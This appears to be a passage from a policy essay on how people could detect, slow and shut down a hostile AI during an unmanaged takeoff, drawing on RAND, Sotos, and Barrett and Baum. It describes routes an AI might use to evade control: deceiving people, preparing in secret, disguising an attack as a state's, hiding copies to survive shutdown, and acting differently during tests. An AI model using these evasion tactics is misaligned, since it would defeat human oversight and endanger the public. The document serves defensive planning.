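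Some of these obstacles, such as the time concrete takes to set, do not depend on policy, but others are easy to remove. A government afraid of falling behind can waive inspections, and a company in a hurry can let its AI approve payments that a manager used to check. The aim of a strategy for an unmanaged takeoff is therefore to keep the most useful obstacles in place and use the time they provide.

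Let T be the time the AI needs to gather what its plan requires, D the time people take to notice, and R the time they take to respond. People can stop the plan only if:

D + R < T

Suppose T is 12 months, D is nine and R is six. People would then be three months too late. If tighter control of supplies adds two months to T, better reporting takes two months off D, and rehearsals take two months off R, people finish with three months to spare. Any one of these improvements alone would still leave them a month late.

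### What people can still do in a fast takeoff

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how failures combine to cause an accident. In their tree, a self-improving AI causes a global catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People build an AI that can begin the process.
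3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it.

Blocking any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

They define a soft takeoff as one slow enough for people to intervene significantly, and a hard takeoff as one so rapid that people have no opportunity to intervene. Two measures work only in a soft takeoff. People with enhanced abilities, for example through brain–computer interfaces, might keep up with an AI that improved gradually. Trainers might also shape its goals as it learned, rewarding and punishing it somewhat as parents do a child. The other rows of this table follow from the definitions:

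| Measure | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Useful before and during the takeoff | Useful only before |
| Research on safe design | Useful before and during the takeoff | Useful only before |
| Enhancing people's abilities | Might let people keep up | Too slow |
| Confinement, such as an AI that can only answer questions | People may have time to repair it | Has to work the first time |
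| Other AIs that restrain the dangerous one | People may have time to build them | Have to exist already |
| Shaping the AI's goals as it learns | Possible | Impossible |

Nobody can adjust the AI during a hard takeoff, so its original design matters most. Barrett and Baum also write that an AI built earlier would have slower hardware and might take off more gradually, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe. One way they say a hard takeoff could happen is if the AI can immediately use an abundance of chips, and the world has far more chips now than in 2016.

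The model is less informative about cases in between. If a takeoff lasted four months and nobody could halt it, people could still do a great deal, but the definitions don't cover such a case. Barrett and Baum also leave out containment by the rest of society, such as tighter security at laboratories, though this may be most of what people can still do in an unmanaged takeoff.

### The vulnerability window

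John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) for concentrating on that kind of containment. He distinguishes an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. Stalin's security police killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos points out that Stalin could not have done that with the same brain in Switzerland.

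Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a plan that people cannot defeat. But the plan requires something that does not exist yet, such as 5G transmitters every 1,000 feet across the world. Covering just the land would take about 1.6 billion transmitters, and installing them would take more than four years even at a million a day. Sotos calls such a delay a "vulnerability window", during which people who have prepared could still block the plan.

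One objection is that an intelligent AI would choose a different plan. Sotos himself says that a new superintelligence would not have to invent a way to destroy civilisation, because several are already available. It could also deceive people into collecting what it needed, or prepare in secret, as Bostrom expects. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI which had already taken control would not need to hurry. Even if its plan for killing people were slow, they would no longer be able to use that time to stop it.

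These objections show that the window is only as long as the AI's quickest workable plan. Suppose it has three plans that would take two days, six months and three years. Blocking the two-day plan lengthens the window to six months, while making the three-year plan harder doesn't lengthen it. People should therefore begin with the dangerous systems that already exist, as Sotos also recommends.

He has another reason for this priority, which is that people can misuse the same systems. If N people could each end civilisation, and each has a small chance P of doing so in any year, the median time until somebody does is roughly:

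ln 2 / (N × P) years

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of them shortens it by only 28 days, which is why Sotos calls superintelligence unimportant.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance a year of ending civilisation, about as dangerous as 50,000 of these people. Adding it to the original 3,000 cuts civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to about 13. He argues that biotechnology will give at least 50,000 people this ability before a superintelligence appears. That is a guess, but his recommendation does not depend on it. If better security cut the risk from each person and from the AI by 90%, the median would rise about tenfold in either case.

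### Closing the quickest routes

A biological attack would require supplies, and sellers can check who is buying them and why. DNA synthesis companies would close off the mail-order route that Yudkowsky described in 2011 if they all screened the sequences they received. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also recommends monitoring bioengineering equipment. Prevention is especially valuable here because, as Sotos notes, defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack and make sure their medicines are safe, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

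For infrastructure, Gruetzemacher distinguishes situations in which people could regain control from an AI only at great sacrifice from those in which they could not regain it at all. The aim is to keep recovery possible, even if it requires great sacrifice. He suggests that every large power system should have a physical shutdown that people control and software alone cannot bypass. Restarting the system would require two people to prove their identities in person. Autonomous robots would need regular coded permission from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this. These measures would help only if manufacturers installed them before the crisis, and in a race, a manufacturer might leave them out to save money.

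Computer networks are harder to protect, but some protections do not depend on being cleverer than the attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, give the example of a one-time pad. Two people share a secret list of random letters, use each letter to scramble one letter of a message, and never use the list again. If the AI knows nothing else about the message, four scrambled letters are equally likely to stand for any of 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, so greater intelligence would not help it work out which one is right.

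The AI could still steal the list or trick somebody who has it, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve important actions. The AI would then have to fool all of them without anybody reporting it. They hope to make an attack slower and easier to notice, which would raise T and lower D, but they do not promise perfect security. Most of the software that runs a power station has no mathematical guarantee like the one-time pad's, so these methods can protect an emergency order more easily than the machine that must carry it out.

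### Working without AI

People can switch off an AI only if they can manage without it for a while. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends that infrastructure companies keep manual controls and alternative communications even when AI is cheaper. A household could similarly keep some money in an account that its AI agent cannot access.

Jackson also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without stopping everyone else's. Operators currently have trouble telling which customer's system is causing harm. A government might hesitate to close a whole site that also serves hospitals, but it could stop a single customer's AI much sooner.

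Nobody can force every company to pay for these precautions in an unmanaged takeoff, so Jackson's argument from self-interest is useful. Suppose AI earns a leading company $100 billion a year, but AI accidents cost it $102 billion. A slower rival earns the same once it catches up, and its accidents cost 5% less, or $96.9 billion. The leader loses $2 billion a year while the rival makes $3.1 billion. But a company gains much less from preventing harm to other people. Jackson acknowledges that businesses may also invest too little in precautions if they expect a careless neighbour's failure to spread to them anyway.

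### Rehearsing a shutdown

A government that has never practised a shutdown may spend the time it has to respond working out whom to contact. Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for hostile AIs. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, such as trading programs that set one another off. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdowns. A hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did, so he proposes increasingly severe steps, starting with isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and data centres, and finally cutting off power and factories.

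He suggests taking each step roughly when the damage from the AI exceeds the damage the step would do. This rule could be dangerous if it counts only damage already done. Suppose a regional blackout would cost $50 billion, and an AI has done $5 billion of damage, a figure that doubles every week. The total would take more than three weeks to reach $50 billion, and by then the AI might have spread beyond the region. Officials should compare the cost of the blackout with the damage they expect if they wait.

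Stores of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher warns that hidden copies of the AI could survive the shutdown and try again, using what the AI learned from its first attempt. The only certain remedy he offers is to keep some of the restrictions in place indefinitely.

Backups, manual controls, secure communications and better network security are the safest investments, because they would help against a hostile government, criminals, an accident or a rogue AI. Screening DNA orders helps against human terrorists as well as AI, but not against a cyberattack. Switching off an AI's data centre helps only if that AI is causing the trouble and has not spread elsewhere.

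### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how American officials might respond to an attack when they did not know who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the National Security Council, who had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former heads of government bodies or other senior leaders, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

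In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

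The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

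The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with a rogue AI. A rogue AI that made its attack look Chinese might therefore gain more time than one that merely hid. The players wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly and a private channel to China set up in advance.

They also looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the government could shut down so many machines. It would need to know where they were, which were most vulnerable, and which companies, some of them foreign, could switch them off.

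By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. They suggested countermeasures ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

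The exercise is better evidence of how people would decide than of what AI could do. RAND decided in advance that the agents would spread within a week, so the players' pessimism does not show that real agents could. RAND also told the players in the second turn who the attacker was, while a real president might never be certain. But the problem of identifying the attacker came up in every group, and it would arise even with a much weaker AI.

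### Plans for an emergency

In separate work on loss-of-control emergencies, RAND found no agreed threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. Developers would set rules for whom to alert and practise them regularly. Governments would track computing power, consider requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

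These recommendations would mostly reduce D and R. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. Detection is difficult partly because models may behave differently during tests and people can modify open models without their developers' knowledge. A reporting law would not help with undetected incidents.

Governments have begun to prepare. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a California law, a US Senate bill and a European code of practice all mention loss of control, but officials still lack a shared, practical definition of it. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open who would have the authority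 to do what. During a fast takeoff, officials might spend much of the time they had to respond deciding this.

### If an early attempt fails

If an AI tries to seize power before it is strong enough, as in the story of the valley, and people stop it, they might agree to strict controls that they had refused before. The failed attempt could then turn an unmanaged takeoff into a managed one.

Planners cannot be sure that such an attempt will happen. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a post on LessWrong, argues that there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anybody and one too strong to fail. An AI within that range would probably realise it and wait. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it, or that overestimated its strength, might still act too soon. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that such a misjudgement is more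 plausible because AIs can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. The range may also be wider than the LessWrong post suggests, since roughly half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, even though the people behind them were strong enough to try.

People might also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the responses to two disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. After COVID-19, governments did little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible. The page predicts that AI companies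 will do worse than NASA because they cannot trace a model's behaviour to a particular fault. This has become less true, since Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty training environments.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, lists what an event would need to produce effective controls. It has to happen early enough, come as a sudden shock, and appear to have been caused by AI. It also has to turn people against further AI development, and someone needs to have a suitable policy ready.

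Past cyberattacks show how much the public's experience matters. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remembered it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company stopped pumping, although the criminals never touched the pipeline's controls, and drivers queued for petrol.

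According to the post, even a dramatic attack is unlikely to lead to limits on AI, because governments might respond by buying more AI to defend themselves. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was clearly the work of AI, but it did not disrupt most people's lives, and the bills in Congress are still proposals.

A failed attempt could also make later AIs more dangerous. Future models may learn which mistakes to avoid from accounts of it in their training data. Developers could add to the danger by training away only the behaviour they can see. Suppose that of 100 AIs with dangerous goals, 90 act rashly and ten wait. Developers catch the 90 and retrain them, which makes half of them safe and teaches the other half to wait. The number of dangerous AIs falls from 100 to 55, but all 55 now wait, so developers no longer get warnings from rash attempts. Real developers would not know how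 many AIs they had made safe.

Planners therefore cannot count on controls following a failed attempt, or assume that the failure would teach every later AI to wait. A later AI might face a different deadline or misjudge its strength in a new way. Governments can prepare for both possibilities by drafting emergency powers now and continuing to look for hidden goals after the visible attempts stop.

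### Managed and unmanaged takeoffs compared

The best strategy depends on how long resource and social constraints would hold back the AI and whether anyone controls the pace of the takeoff. If the constraints last for years, whoever controls the pace can study each new model before allowing the next. If nobody controls it, people can spend those years improving their defences and watching for unusual purchases. If the constraints last only months, nobody has time to rebuild the power grid, so both strategies depend on having decisions and equipment ready beforehand.

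The two strategies are most alike when the constraints hardly matter. Almost everything then depends on what people did before the takeoff began, including whether they started it.

| How long the constraints last | Most useful measure in a managed takeoff | Most useful measure in an unmanaged takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Testing each model before developers may use it to build the next | Securing dangerous supplies and infrastructure while monitoring large purchases |
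| Months | Authority to halt training within days | A rehearsed shutdown, with essential services able to run without AI |
| Hardly at all | Refusing to start until developers can show that the design is safe | Safe design by whoever starts first, with existing weapons already secured |
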